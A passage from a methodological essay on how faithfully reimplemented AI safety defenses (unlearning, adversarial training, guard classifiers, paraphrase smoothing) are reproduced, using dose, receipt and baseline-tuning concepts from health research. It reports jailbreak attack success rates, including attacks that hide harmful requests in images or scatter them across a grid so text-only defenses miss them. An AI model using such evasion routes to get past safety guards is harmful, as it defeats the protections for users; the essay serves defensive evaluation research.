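A matching loss also leaves much of a method unchecked. The ME+AP port's loss agrees exactly with its reference, but the port trains a small set of added weights where the released version trains the whole model. The MemFlex port's loss also agrees exactly, but its procedure for choosing which weights to change can never select half of the candidates. The ReLearn port's loss matches its reference, but the port builds its training examples from fixed templates, whereas the original has a language model write them. The team lists ten ports that depart from their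 releases in ways that someone rerunning them would notice, including ELM's, which omits one of the three terms in its loss. Even a port that passes can fail to reproduce the published result, as SimNPO's did.

Differential testing would not have caught the leak to SemanticSmooth's judge either. The test gives both programs the same input, so it cannot reveal that the input was wrong. An auditor can find that kind of error by tracing the data from one component to the next, but can easily miss a small numerical mistake in the code that a differential test finds immediately. The two methods work best together, and a study that reports only one has checked only part of adherence.

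### Whether fixing a bug reduces fidelity

The large differences for SKU and LLMU come from a repair to the released code. Training code handles texts in batches and fills out the shorter ones with a padding token, which the loss is supposed to ignore. The released code for both methods assumes that the padding token and the token marking the end of a text have different IDs, but they share one in the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Yu and colleagues used. The unchanged code would no longer compute the loss that its authors describe, so the team changed how it identifies padding.

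This repair increases fidelity to the papers, because the port computes the loss they describe and the unmodified code would not, but it reduces fidelity to the released code by the amounts in the table. Which original matters depends on the claim. A study of whether LLMU's method works on Llama-3.1 should use the repaired version, while a study of what people will get if they download LLMU and run it on Llama-3.1 should leave the bug in.

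Code copied exactly may still behave differently on a new base model. The released code for another method, FALCON, selects the weights to edit by their position in a list. This selects the intended weights on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but different ones on Qwen3.5-9B. The team's port looks the weights up by name instead, so its code differs from the original but edits the intended weights in all three models.

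UNDIAL is a harder case because the fault does not depend on the base model. Training code uses the number −100 to mark positions that the loss should skip. OpenUnlearning's version of UNDIAL treats −100 as a vocabulary index counted from the end, so it lowers the score of an arbitrary token at every position it should skip. It also includes those positions when it averages the loss. The toolkit's WGA function handles both steps correctly, so the fault is confined to the UNDIAL function. Yu and colleagues corrected it and reported the result under a separate name, UNDIAL-corrected.

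The new name separates evidence about the loss in the UNDIAL paper, which the corrected function implements, from evidence about OpenUnlearning's faulty version. In a comparison of six methods over three seeds, UNDIAL-corrected came first on Llama-3.1-8B. This result doesn't establish how the error affected earlier studies that used the faulty function, whose UNDIAL scores might have been higher or lower without it.

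A repair could also remove something that made a defense work. Suppose a paper reports strong results, its code contains a bug, and the results disappear when someone fixes the bug. The repaired code matches the paper's description, so its failure is evidence that the description leaves out whatever produced the results, but it does not show that the released code fails. Running both versions with the same settings and seeds would separate the effect of the bug from the effect of the method, and would usually require only one extra set of runs.

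This assumes that researchers can recognize a bug. SKU's loss includes a term for preserving useful behavior, and part of that term has a negative sign that a reader might take for a mistake. The team kept it because it is part of the published method. A reasonable rule is to count a change as a repair only if the paper or its authors establish what the code should do, regardless of the results. A team that changes the code because the scores look poor is adapting the method, and the new scores apply to the adapted version.

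By that rule, some of the other changes in *K-Bench* are not repairs. The SKU port limits the size of each training update, which the released code does not do. This changes the course of training, though the loss remains as published. The port of REVS, a method that edits weights directly, departs further from the released code. The released code stops with an error if an internal calculation is off by more than 0.00005. The port allows a discrepancy of up to 0.05 and, above that, skips the edit and continues. Yu and colleagues introduced this change to keep the Mistral-7B run from breaking down, then applied it to all three base models. The port counts skipped edits only on Qwen3.5-9B, so there is no record of how many of the prescribed edits it made on the other two.

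## Dosage and receipt: how much of the defense was applied and whether it took effect

A reimplementation can include every prescribed component and still apply too little of the defense. The REVS port in *K-Bench* may have done this by skipping an unrecorded number of edits. Even the full prescribed amount may leave a model almost unchanged. Readers therefore need to know the dosage (how much of the defense was applied) and whether there was receipt (the immediate change in the model that the defense should cause).

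### Dose delivered and dose received

Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe (2019), in *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*, reviewed 130 studies and found that researchers used "dose" for how much of a program staff provided, how much participants took up, and sometimes the quality of delivery. The clearest distinction was between *dose delivered*, the amount that providers supply, and *dose received*, the extent to which participants engage with or use it. *Process Evaluation of a Multidisciplinary Care Program for Patients Undergoing Gynaecological Surgery* measured both for a web portal. Dose delivered was the number of accounts the researchers created divided by the number of patients, and dose received was the share of patients who used the portal as their health care providers recommended.

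For adversarial training, the amount of the dose delivered could be the strength of the training attacks, its frequency the share of training steps that include an attack, its duration the total number of training steps, and its coverage the range of harms the attacks cover.

For a model, "dose received" is probably most useful if it means the part of the delivered dose that reaches the model in a form that can affect it. For example, SemanticSmooth, the paraphrase-and-vote defense, has to generate its paraphrases with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues point out that without randomness, five paraphrases would be identical and the vote would be meaningless. A log would still record five paraphrases, even though the defense would have the effect of one.

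| Defense | Dose delivered | What can make the dose received smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Number and variety of training examples; strength of the training attacks | Attacks too weak to find the model's mistakes |
| Tamper-resistant training | Training steps; number, length and variety of simulated fine-tuning attacks | Simulated attacks that barely damage the safeguards |
| Unlearning | Passes through the forget set; number of layers or weights changed | A learning rate too low to matter; skipped edits |
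| Guard classifier | Size and variety of its safety data; share of traffic screened | Harmful content in a form the guard cannot read |
| Input smoothing | Number of altered copies per query | Identical copies; an attack hidden in a part that stays unaltered |

Carroll and colleagues describe a violence prevention program whose evaluators had to interview and survey staff to learn whether it had run as often and for as long as prescribed. It had done so in only a little over half of cases. A training script can record every step, but someone has to program it to count the right things.

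It also helps to set a minimum dose in advance. *Firm, yet flexible* (Albers, Verweij and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in 16 Swiss intensive care units in which nurses support the families of critically ill patients. The nurses adapt the support to each family, but the researchers fixed a minimum dose beforehand because they would otherwise struggle to attribute any result to the program. A team that reimplements a defense could do the same before it sees any attack results.

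### Counting the dose

Papers often report the number of training steps, but the same number of steps can give very different doses. Suppose the developers of a defense train for 1,000 steps with 64 examples in each step, so the model trains on 1,000 × 64 = 64,000 examples. Another team has less memory on its hardware and reduces the batch to 8 examples, but keeps the 1,000 steps. Its model trains on only 8,000 examples, an eighth of the original dose. If the safety dataset has 16,000 examples, the original model goes through all of it four times, while the copy goes through only half of it once.

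The second team could instead train for 8,000 steps, which restores the total number of examples but also updates the model eight times as often. At the same learning rate, this may produce a quite different model. *Gradient accumulation* is a closer match. The software adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update, so with eight batches of 8, each of the 1,000 updates again draws on 64 examples. Yu and colleagues list an accumulation of eight for their unlearning runs, and a reader who overlooked that setting would misjudge the number of examples per update by a factor of eight.

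Variety matters too. Sixty-four passes through 1,000 examples also come to 64,000, but the model is trained on far fewer kinds of harmful request than in four passes through 16,000. AISafetyLab's limit of about 1,000 training examples for each defense therefore reduces variety, and extra steps cannot make up for that.

For adversarial training, the strength of the training attack is also part of the dose. The method looks for weights θ that solve

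minimize over θ: Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where x is a training example, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the example, and ε is the largest change allowed. The sum runs over all the training examples. Software can only approximate the inner maximum, usually with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which changes the example in small steps and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the limit.

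In a standard setup for adversarial training on images, the attack can raise or lower each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. It takes ten steps of 2/255, enough to cross from one end of the allowed range to the other. A team that takes only three steps to save time would still report adversarial training at 8/255, but its attack could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting point and might never reach the most damaging change.

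### When a larger dose is worse

About half of the studies that Rowbotham and colleagues reviewed related dose to outcomes. In one telephone weight-loss program, for instance, participants who received more counseling calls lost more weight. But Rowbotham and colleagues caution that talk of dose tends to imply that more of a program produces more of the effect, which may not be how the program works.

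Adversarial training of image classifiers is a well-documented exception. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and tracked its *robust error*, the share of test images it misclassified under attack. Robust error fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at 100 passes through the data. It then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, even though the model kept improving on attacked versions of its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter called this *robust overfitting*.

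The same thing happened on other datasets. When Rice and colleagues kept training published models for ImageNet, a much larger dataset, robust error rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent.

These results changed how several newer methods compared with plain adversarial training. One of them, TRADES, had a published robust error of 43.4 percent, measured on a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from partway through training. Researchers regarded this as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 percent. They also stopped plain adversarial training early and tested it with the same network design and attack as TRADES. Its robust error was 42.3 percent, slightly better than that of TRADES. With their own, slightly stronger version of the attack, the errors were 43.2 percent for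 plain training and 45.0 percent for TRADES.

A researcher who trains a baseline to the end, perhaps to be fair to it, can therefore weaken it by several points. The stopping rule is part of the dose, so a copy needs either the original rule or a good substitute. Rice and colleagues chose their best checkpoints using the test set, which a fair evaluation should not do, but they showed that this was not essential. With a smaller network, they set aside 1,000 training images, stopped when performance on those images was best, and got a robust error of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the best checkpoint on the test set.

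None of the several other remedies they tried did better on its own than early stopping. But combining early stopping with extra images that another classifier had labeled reduced robust error to 40.2 percent.

Later work has refined this picture without overturning it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is more severe when the training attack is allowed larger changes and fairly mild when changes are limited to 2/255, so the best length of training depends on the strength of the attack. *Does Order Matter* (2026) surveys later explanations, including some that trace the problem to particular subsets of the attacked examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a reformulated version of adversarial training eliminates robust overfitting, although another passage says only that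 the method mitigates it. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), robust overfitting remains a central difficulty of adversarial training, and early stopping and averaging the weights of several checkpoints only partly solve it.

This evidence all comes from image classifiers, and the best stopping point for one defense is a poor guide to the best one for another. Still, it means that training a baseline for longer than the original was trained doesn't guarantee a fair test.

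### Doubling the number of copies in SemanticSmooth

A larger dose can also make little difference. Zhang and colleagues first ran SemanticSmooth with five paraphrases per request, half its developers' default of ten. The smaller dose could have explained its poor results, so they repeated all eleven attacks on the model Qwen2.5-VL with ten paraphrases and the other settings unchanged.

The average attack success rate fell from 23.5 to 22.0 percent, and eight of the eleven attacks became less successful. But the combined rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, rose from 81 to 83 percent. Both can happen because the combined rate also depends on how much the attacks overlap. If two attacks succeed on the same 30 requests out of 100, the average and the combined rate are both 30 percent. If each instead succeeds on 25 requests, with 10 in common, the average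 falls to 25 percent but the combined rate rises to 40 percent.

Doubling the dose from five to ten paraphrases had no detectable effect on the combined rate, which rose from 81 to 83 percent. Ten paraphrases protected the model on four requests where five paraphrases had failed, and failed on six where five had worked. Chance easily explains this difference (p = 0.75), so the increase is not evidence that more paraphrases do harm.

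Coverage may help explain why. SemanticSmooth paraphrases only the text of a request, and six of the eleven attacks put the harmful content in an image, which the defense passes on unchanged. For those attacks, the dose that reaches the harmful content is zero, however many paraphrases the defense makes.

The rerun removes one objection to the baseline, but others remain because Zhang and colleagues used only one type of paraphrase, a summary, and generated it with a separate small model. Still, rerunning a baseline at its original dose directly tests whether a smaller dose mattered, which is more convincing than arguing that it shouldn't have.

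### Receipt and manipulation checks

Health researchers assess receipt by checking whether participants understood a program and can do what it taught them. *Methods used to address fidelity of receipt in health intervention research* (Rixon, Baron and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which researchers taught menopausal women a breathing technique and then watched them demonstrate it. Of 168 papers that reported on fidelity and cited a framework that includes receipt, only 33 addressed receipt. Some studies measured it by attendance or satisfaction, neither of which shows that participants learned anything. Similarly, a completed training run does not show that a defense took effect in the model.

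Psychologists use a similar test called a *manipulation check*. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether anger makes people take more risks. She asks half of the participants to write about something that infuriated them and the other half to write about their journey to work. She then asks them all how angry they feel before offering them a gamble. If the two groups are equally calm, the writing task did not make the first group angrier, so their choices in the gamble can't show whether anger makes people take more risks.

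The equivalent for a defense is to test its immediate effect before running the attacks of interest, and to compare it with the undefended base model. This is easier in one respect, because testing a saved model doesn't change its weights, whereas asking people about their anger can change how they feel or reveal the purpose of the experiment.

Researchers disagree about whether receipt is part of fidelity. *Scoping review of fidelity strategies used in behaviour change trials* describes two views. Some researchers treat receipt as a component of fidelity, while others, including Carroll and colleagues, treat it as an influence on fidelity. *Focusing on fidelity* also notes the disagreement and finds that researchers measure delivery more than anything else.

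For defenses, the second view seems to fit better. If a copy on the original base model follows the method and applies the full dose but shows no immediate effect, the copy probably has an undetected fault, or the description is incomplete. If this happens only on a new base model, the copy may be faithful and the method may not work on that model at that dose. A failed receipt check therefore doesn't prove that the team copied the defense badly. But in either case, a later failure under attack is very weak evidence about whether the original withstands attacks.

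### Checks on immediate effects

**Training loss** is the easiest check, since most training scripts already record it. If the loss hardly changes, the model has probably learned nothing. A falling loss is weaker evidence that the defense took effect, because robust overfitting occurs while training loss is still improving. If the developers published their training logs, a reimplementer can compare their own loss curve with the original.

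**Changes in representations** are more informative for a defense that acts on a model's internal activity. Yu and colleagues tested LEACE, which finds and removes a direction in that activity that distinguishes people the model should forget from people it should remember. Their program ran without errors but left the activity unchanged. The association between the activity and the two groups measured between 0.00013 and 0.0012, and the program ignored anything below 0.01, so it found no direction to remove. With the secrets stored in a database, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B leaked them on 85.5 percent of queries both with and without LEACE.

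Leak rates alone would have made LEACE look ineffective. Yu and colleagues labeled it a "no-op" and attributed the result to the program's settings, not to the method. They had some reason to think there was a signal to remove, because in 18 of 27 diagnostic tests the association was stronger than random labels would usually produce.

A change in internal activity isn't enough either, because it has to be the right change. Yu and colleagues therefore included a control that changed the activity by a similar amount in a random direction. When the secrets were in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, this control lowered the leak rate only from 68.2 to 67.0 percent.

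**Behavior on the defense's own training distribution** is usually the most direct check. An adversarially trained model should resist the attack it trained on, at the same strength. A model with tamper-resistant training should withstand the fine-tuning attacks simulated in its training. A guard should correctly classify new examples of the kind it trained on. An unlearned model should fail to correctly answer ordinary questions about the forget set. If the defense fails these tests, its failure against harder attacks is unsurprising.

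Yu and colleagues report such results for five unlearning methods. They planted facts about invented people in each base model, then tried to remove some of those facts. Every method used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on the facts to be kept. NPO+KL is NPO with an added penalty for changing the model's answers about the facts to be kept. IDK trains the model to answer "I don't know". In the table, the first number is the model's recall of the targeted facts when asked about them directly, and the second is a score for how useful the model remains.

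| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.779; 0.900 | 0.831; 0.910 | 0.790; 0.898 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.003; 0.003 | 0.000; 0.000 | 0.356; 0.505 |
| Gradient difference | 0.034; 0.128 | 0.045; 0.499 | 0.004; 0.006 |
| NPO | 0.524; 0.900 | 0.040; 0.851 | 0.558; 0.891 |
| NPO+KL | 0.742; 0.913 | 0.612; 0.878 | 0.781; 0.882 |
| IDK | 0.571; 0.900 | 0.200; 0.749 | 0.443; 0.910 |
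| Model that never saw the targeted facts | 0.030; 0.900 | 0.048; 0.916 | 0.044; 0.900 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, NPO+KL barely changed recall, which went from 0.790 to 0.781. The model's leak score as an agent was 0.769 before unlearning and 0.773 after. Because the model had not forgotten the facts, we can't tell from this experiment whether forgetting by NPO+KL would carry over to an agent.

The training budget that was far too small for another method was far too large for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting model passes a test of recall with a score of 0.003, but only because it has become useless. A receipt check therefore needs a second measure that would reveal this kind of damage, just as an attack success rate needs a measure of over-refusal.

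Answers to open-ended questions can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. When Yu and colleagues gave the Llama model four possible answers to choose from, the NPO version still picked the right one 95 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the model that had never seen the facts.

### Why a new base model changes receipt

The NPO row shows how much the base model can matter. The same number of passes and the same learning rate removed about 95 percent of the recall on Mistral-7B but only about a third on the other two models. Some of this difference may come from the setup, because the team calibrated the fact-planting step separately for each model. The side effects also differed. On Mistral-7B, 55 percent of the agent's runs broke down after NPO, while none had before.

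This is to be expected because models differ in how strongly they encode a fact and in how far a given learning rate moves them. A setting such as "change layer 16" targets the middle of a 32-layer model, but a point one third of the way through a 48-layer model. A defense's effect can also depend on model size. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* notes that larger image classifiers usually become much more robust than small ones under the same adversarial training.

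A port that keeps every setting fixed therefore matches the original's dose delivered, but not necessarily its effect. In medicine, a dose is an amount given at one time, while a dosage is a schedule. Rowbotham and colleagues prefer "dosage" because providers can adjust it as they see results. A team could similarly adjust training on a new base model until the receipt check gives about the same result as on the original model. It should use only the receipt check for this, because adjusting the dose to the final attack results would be tuning hyperparameters on the test itself.

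The rankings in *K-Bench* illustrate what can happen with a fixed budget. Yu and colleagues ran twenty published unlearning methods on all three base models. They scored each from 0 to 1 on whether it stopped the leaks, spared other knowledge and left the agent working. They recorded a collapse if at least half of the agent's runs failed. A different method came first on each model:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
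|---|---|---|---|
| FLAT | **0.763** | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| RMU | Collapsed | **0.726** | 0.530 |
| LoKU | Collapsed | Collapsed | **0.743** |
| No unlearning | 0.210 | 0.486 | 0.231 |

Some of these positions are fragile. Each score comes from a single seed, and on Mistral-7B the runner-up, WGA, was only 0.004 behind RMU. Methods could also count as collapsed unusually easily on Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama agent already failed in nearly half of its runs before any unlearning, so a method could reach the collapse threshold by adding only 2.5 percentage points to the failure rate. This happened to ECO, a reference method outside the ranking that scored above 0.9 on both other models. Only four of the twenty methods avoided collapse on Llama, compared with nine on Mistral-7B and fifteen on Qwen3.5-9B.

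Even so, FLAT ranked first on one model and collapsed on the other two, a split that would be hard to explain away. If its developers had published results only for Llama, and another team had tested a perfect copy only on Mistral, the two papers would appear to contradict each other. Yu and colleagues say that their results neither reproduce nor refute what each method achieved on its original benchmark.

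As a form of manipulation check on the experiment itself, they also require the untreated agent to leak the planted secrets on at least 10 percent of queries before they score any method. Mistral-7B failed this test when the secrets were in its prompt, because it often refused to repeat them. They give no verdicts for that setting, where the low leak rate would have made every method look successful.

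### Guards that respond differently to the same input

The same addition can affect two guards very differently, even though guards need no retraining when a team moves them to a new system. When Zhang and colleagues added their image transcripts, LlamaGuard-3 blocked 9 percentage points more harmless requests and WildGuard blocked 69 points more, while their gains against attacks were much closer, at 70 and 84 points. The same model produced the transcripts for both guards, so the difference must come from how each guard responds to text it did not previously receive. Researchers who tested the transcription step with only one of these guards would have concluded either that it causes few additional harmless requests to be blocked or that it is impractical, depending on which guard they used.

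Another guard in the study, GuardReasoner-VL, can read images by itself. It gained much less from the transcript, blocking only 17 percentage points more of the attacks, as expected if the transcript works by supplying missing information.

The choice of protected model can also change how much of the defense reaches the guard, because in Zhang and colleagues' defense that model restates the disguised requests. For requests hidden in images, InternVL3's restatements preserved the meaning 83 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL's 61 percent. For one attack, which scatters the request across a grid, the figures were 59 and 16 percent. Moving this defense from InternVL3 to Qwen2.5-VL would therefore reduce the dose the guard receives, even if the code stayed the same.

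Differences between base models can also look like effects of a defense. Without any defense, Qwen2.5-VL refused 26 percent of harmless requests and InternVL3 refused 53 percent. With SemanticSmooth, they refused 24 and 50 percent of the same requests. SemanticSmooth did not increase refusals on either model, and InternVL3 already had the higher refusal rate without it.

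## Quality of delivery: tuning effort and the record of weak baselines

A therapist can cover every item in a manual and still deliver the therapy badly, for instance by reading the questions in a flat voice and moving on before the client has finished answering. The session would get full marks on an adherence checklist, but its *quality of delivery* would be poor. For a reimplemented defense, quality of delivery depends mostly on how well the chosen settings suit the method.

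Researchers choose these settings, called *hyperparameters*, before training, and the model does not learn them. They include the learning rate, the weight on each part of the loss, and *weight decay*, a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. A single baseline can easily have dozens of hyperparameters, according to *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021), which presents a shared library of carefully tuned methods.

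Whether a tuning choice is a matter of adherence or quality depends on what the original paper prescribes. If the paper gives a learning rate and the reimplementation uses a different one on the same model and data, the difference is a matter of adherence. If the paper gives no value, or the team has moved to a new base model, the team has to choose a value, and how well it chooses is a matter of quality.

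### Search budgets and why they are unequal

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by training the model several times with different settings and comparing the results. The number of configurations they try is the *search budget*. Trying every combination soon takes a lot of compute, because five values for each of six hyperparameters make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. *Bayesian optimization* needs fewer trials because it uses the results so far to choose the next configuration.

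When two defenses are equally good, the one that gets more tuning scores better on average. Suppose that for each defense, a randomly chosen configuration is equally likely to give any attack success rate between 20 and 40 percent. A single configuration then averages 30 percent, and the lowest rate among *n* configurations averages 20 + 20/(*n* + 1) percent. If a team tries 19 configurations of its own defense and one of its rival's, it can expect to report 21 percent for its own and 30 percent for the rival's. If it tries 19 configurations of each, both average 21 percent.

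Tuning budgets differ between baselines even in papers that tune them. For example, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) lists 7 settings for gradient difference, 12 for NPO and 21 for RMU. Gradient ascent gets no separate search because it has nothing to tune beyond the training schedule.

The largest gap in tuning effort is usually between the baselines and the new method. Researchers developing a method run it repeatedly and fix what isn't working, so much of its tuning happens before the official search begins. *Mixture-of-tastes Models for Representing Users with Diverse Interests* (2017) calls the resulting unfairness "researcher bias" and suggests that it is common. The cost of evaluation adds to this unfairness. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), an unlearning study, a single pass of the final evaluation costs about $180 in fees for the language model that judges the answers.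 Testing 50 configurations would cost about $9,000 per method, so the researchers tuned every method on a cheaper measure.

### Weak baselines in other areas of machine learning

By 2017, several new designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM, then a standard type of network for modeling text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) checked whether the new designs were better or had just received more tuning. They used an automated tuner on the LSTM and two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. The table gives each design's *perplexity* on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

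| Design | Best earlier result | Best result after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Some of the improvement may have come from an optional extra layer that the tuner could add, but another team working at the same time also got an LSTM down to 57.3. The RHN improved much less, probably because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which Melis and colleagues call "nearly unavoidable" when developing a model. Melis and colleagues' own comparison was also somewhat uneven. On a third dataset, they trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors had, and their larger RHN did slightly worse than the published one.

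Research on recommender systems had a similar problem, which the usual signs of careful work did not reveal. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran a Bayesian version of matrix factorization, an old method that predicts how a person will rate a film from patterns in everyone's ratings. An earlier paper had reported an error of 0.8197 for this version on the MovieLens 10M benchmark, one of the worst results on record. With a careful setup, the error was 0.7633, just below the 0.7634 reached by the best method proposed in the previous five years.

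The data for this benchmark were public, the test procedure was simple, and many papers reported statistically significant differences. One gave a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the Bayesian method. But a standard deviation measures how much results vary within one setup, so it cannot show that the setup is poor. Hyperparameter searches had not solved the problem either. Rendle and colleagues suspect that the searches covered the wrong ranges or left out choices such as whether to shuffle the training data. Newcomers to a method may never think of these choices, which experienced users may find too obvious to write down.

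They also blame incentives, and contrast MovieLens with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Contestants benefited from a lower error however they achieved it, so many teams worked on plain matrix factorization and lowered its error from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That drop is slightly larger than the leading entry's improvement in the year between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Researchers who write papers have less reason to improve an old method, since good results from one rarely count as a publishable contribution.

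Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural-network recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They ran these seven with the inventors' reported best settings. For comparison, they tried 35 configurations of each of several simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, showing everyone the most popular items put the right item in the top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the neural method CMN. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

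Tuning does not explain every case. One recommender's large lead depended on an odd split of the data into training and test sets. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data as the recommender's paper described, the lead disappeared.

A weak baseline can also spread by citation. In metric learning, researchers train a model to place similar images close together, so that a search for one photograph of a bird finds others of the same species. Many papers claimed to more than double the performance of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a single 2016 paper. That paper's version of another classic method, the triplet loss, required dissimilar images to be farther apart than similar ones by a margin of 1, when the best value is around 0.1. It also trained on only a small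 fraction of the image combinations in each batch, which is a fault in dosage. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old methods.

Musgrave and colleagues tuned each of 14 methods with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, then trained each one ten times with its best settings. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss narrowly came first, with a correct match as the top result 68.1 percent of the time. On photographs of cars and products, the best newer methods beat it by 3 to 4 points, which is real progress but far less than their papers had claimed.

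### Weight decay in adversarial training

Safety defenses have the same weakness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 published versions of adversarial training for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Such a difference is easy to overlook, so Pang and colleagues used plain adversarial training to train the same network at each value. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly without an attack, under the PGD attack, and under AutoAttack, a tougher combination of four attacks.

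| Weight decay | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Changing the weight decay moved accuracy under PGD by 7 points, but accuracy without an attack by only 0.3. A team that tuned its baseline on ordinary accuracy would choose a weight decay of 0.0002 and lose more than 3 points under AutoAttack without noticing. A weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, so earlier overfitting at the lower values does not fully explain the difference.

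The choice of optimizer mattered about as much. On a smaller network, replacing the usual optimizer with AdamW lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5 to 42.4 percent. The comparison used only one initial learning rate for AdamW, so a better rate might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Still, a toolkit that gives every defense the same optimizer could weaken some of them considerably.

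These experiments also provide a real example of an advantage that disappears under equal search budgets. TRADES, the rival to plain adversarial training, uses a weight decay of 0.0002 in its released code. Pang and colleagues retrained it on the same network at two values, with these results under AutoAttack:

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72 | 52.19 |
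| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 |

Suppose a team tries both values for plain adversarial training but runs TRADES only with the value in its code. The team would report 52.19 for plain training and 50.94 for TRADES, and conclude that plain training is better by 1.25 points. If it also tried both values for TRADES, TRADES would lead by 1.64 points. A team that tuned only TRADES could report a lead of 5.11 points for it. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller leads are uncertain, but unequal tuning is enough to change which method scores higher.

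Weight decay may also explain part of the slight lead over TRADES that Rice and colleagues found for plain adversarial training. They used a weight decay of 0.0005, and Pang and colleagues attribute some of those models' strong performance to their settings.

The retuned TRADES outperformed the original and set a new record on the AutoAttack benchmark at the time. A reimplementation can therefore deliver a method better than its inventors did. The retuned version is good evidence about what the TRADES loss can do, but a poor guide to the robustness of the TRADES model that people can download. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets, and all of them concern image classifiers.

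### Weak baselines in recent work

The problem has persisted despite these warnings. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers on graph learning, which uses data about connected things, such as atoms in a molecule. In 67.1 percent of the papers he analyzed, at least one result was significantly worse than a result another paper had already reported for the same method.

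That figure probably overstates how many papers have badly tuned baselines. The average paper contributes 31 results, and the analysis does not correct for multiple comparisons. If each paper had 20 results with an earlier record to compare against, and each result had a 2.5 percent chance of falling significantly short by chance, about 40 percent of papers would have at least one significant shortfall. The best recorded score may also have been high by chance, or may come from a slightly different test. When neither paper gives a standard deviation, Ritzert counts any difference as significant.

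His figures on severity are harder to attribute to chance. In 38.5 percent of cases, using the method's best recorded score would have closed at least half the gap between its reported score and the best score of any method on that dataset. The problem was less common on a set of benchmarks with a public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up how well a baseline should perform.

Baselines can be too weak even when they need no training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on improving reasoning with reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its answers). The baseline in each was the same model before this training. Most of the papers reported baseline scores well below those in the model's official release or in standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original did when tested correctly. The faults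 were probably in the test settings, such as the prompt format, the limit on answer length, or the way software extracted the final answer.

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not rerun the models. Better test settings might have raised the scores after training too, so their analysis shows that the gains are uncertain, but not that they are zero. A study of a defense could make the same mistake by underestimating the undefended model's general abilities, which would make the damage from the defense look smaller than it is.

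Weak baselines also appear outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of the papers underreported how well the standard methods perform.

In unlearning research, many studies avoid favoritism by using the same settings for every method. *MMUnlearner* (2025) does this and cites fairness as the reason, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses a common learning rate and batch size for most of its eleven methods. But identical settings are fair only if they suit every method about equally well. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested this on models that process both images and text. With shared settings, many runs erased the information the model should have kept about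 as thoroughly as the information it should have forgotten. After a separate settings search for each method, the strongest methods were much more selective. *K-Bench* also used shared settings, which may partly explain its collapses.

### Equal budgets or the original authors' best settings

A team that reimplements a defense can use the best settings from the original paper, or it can search for new settings and give every method the same tuning budget. These two approaches support different claims.

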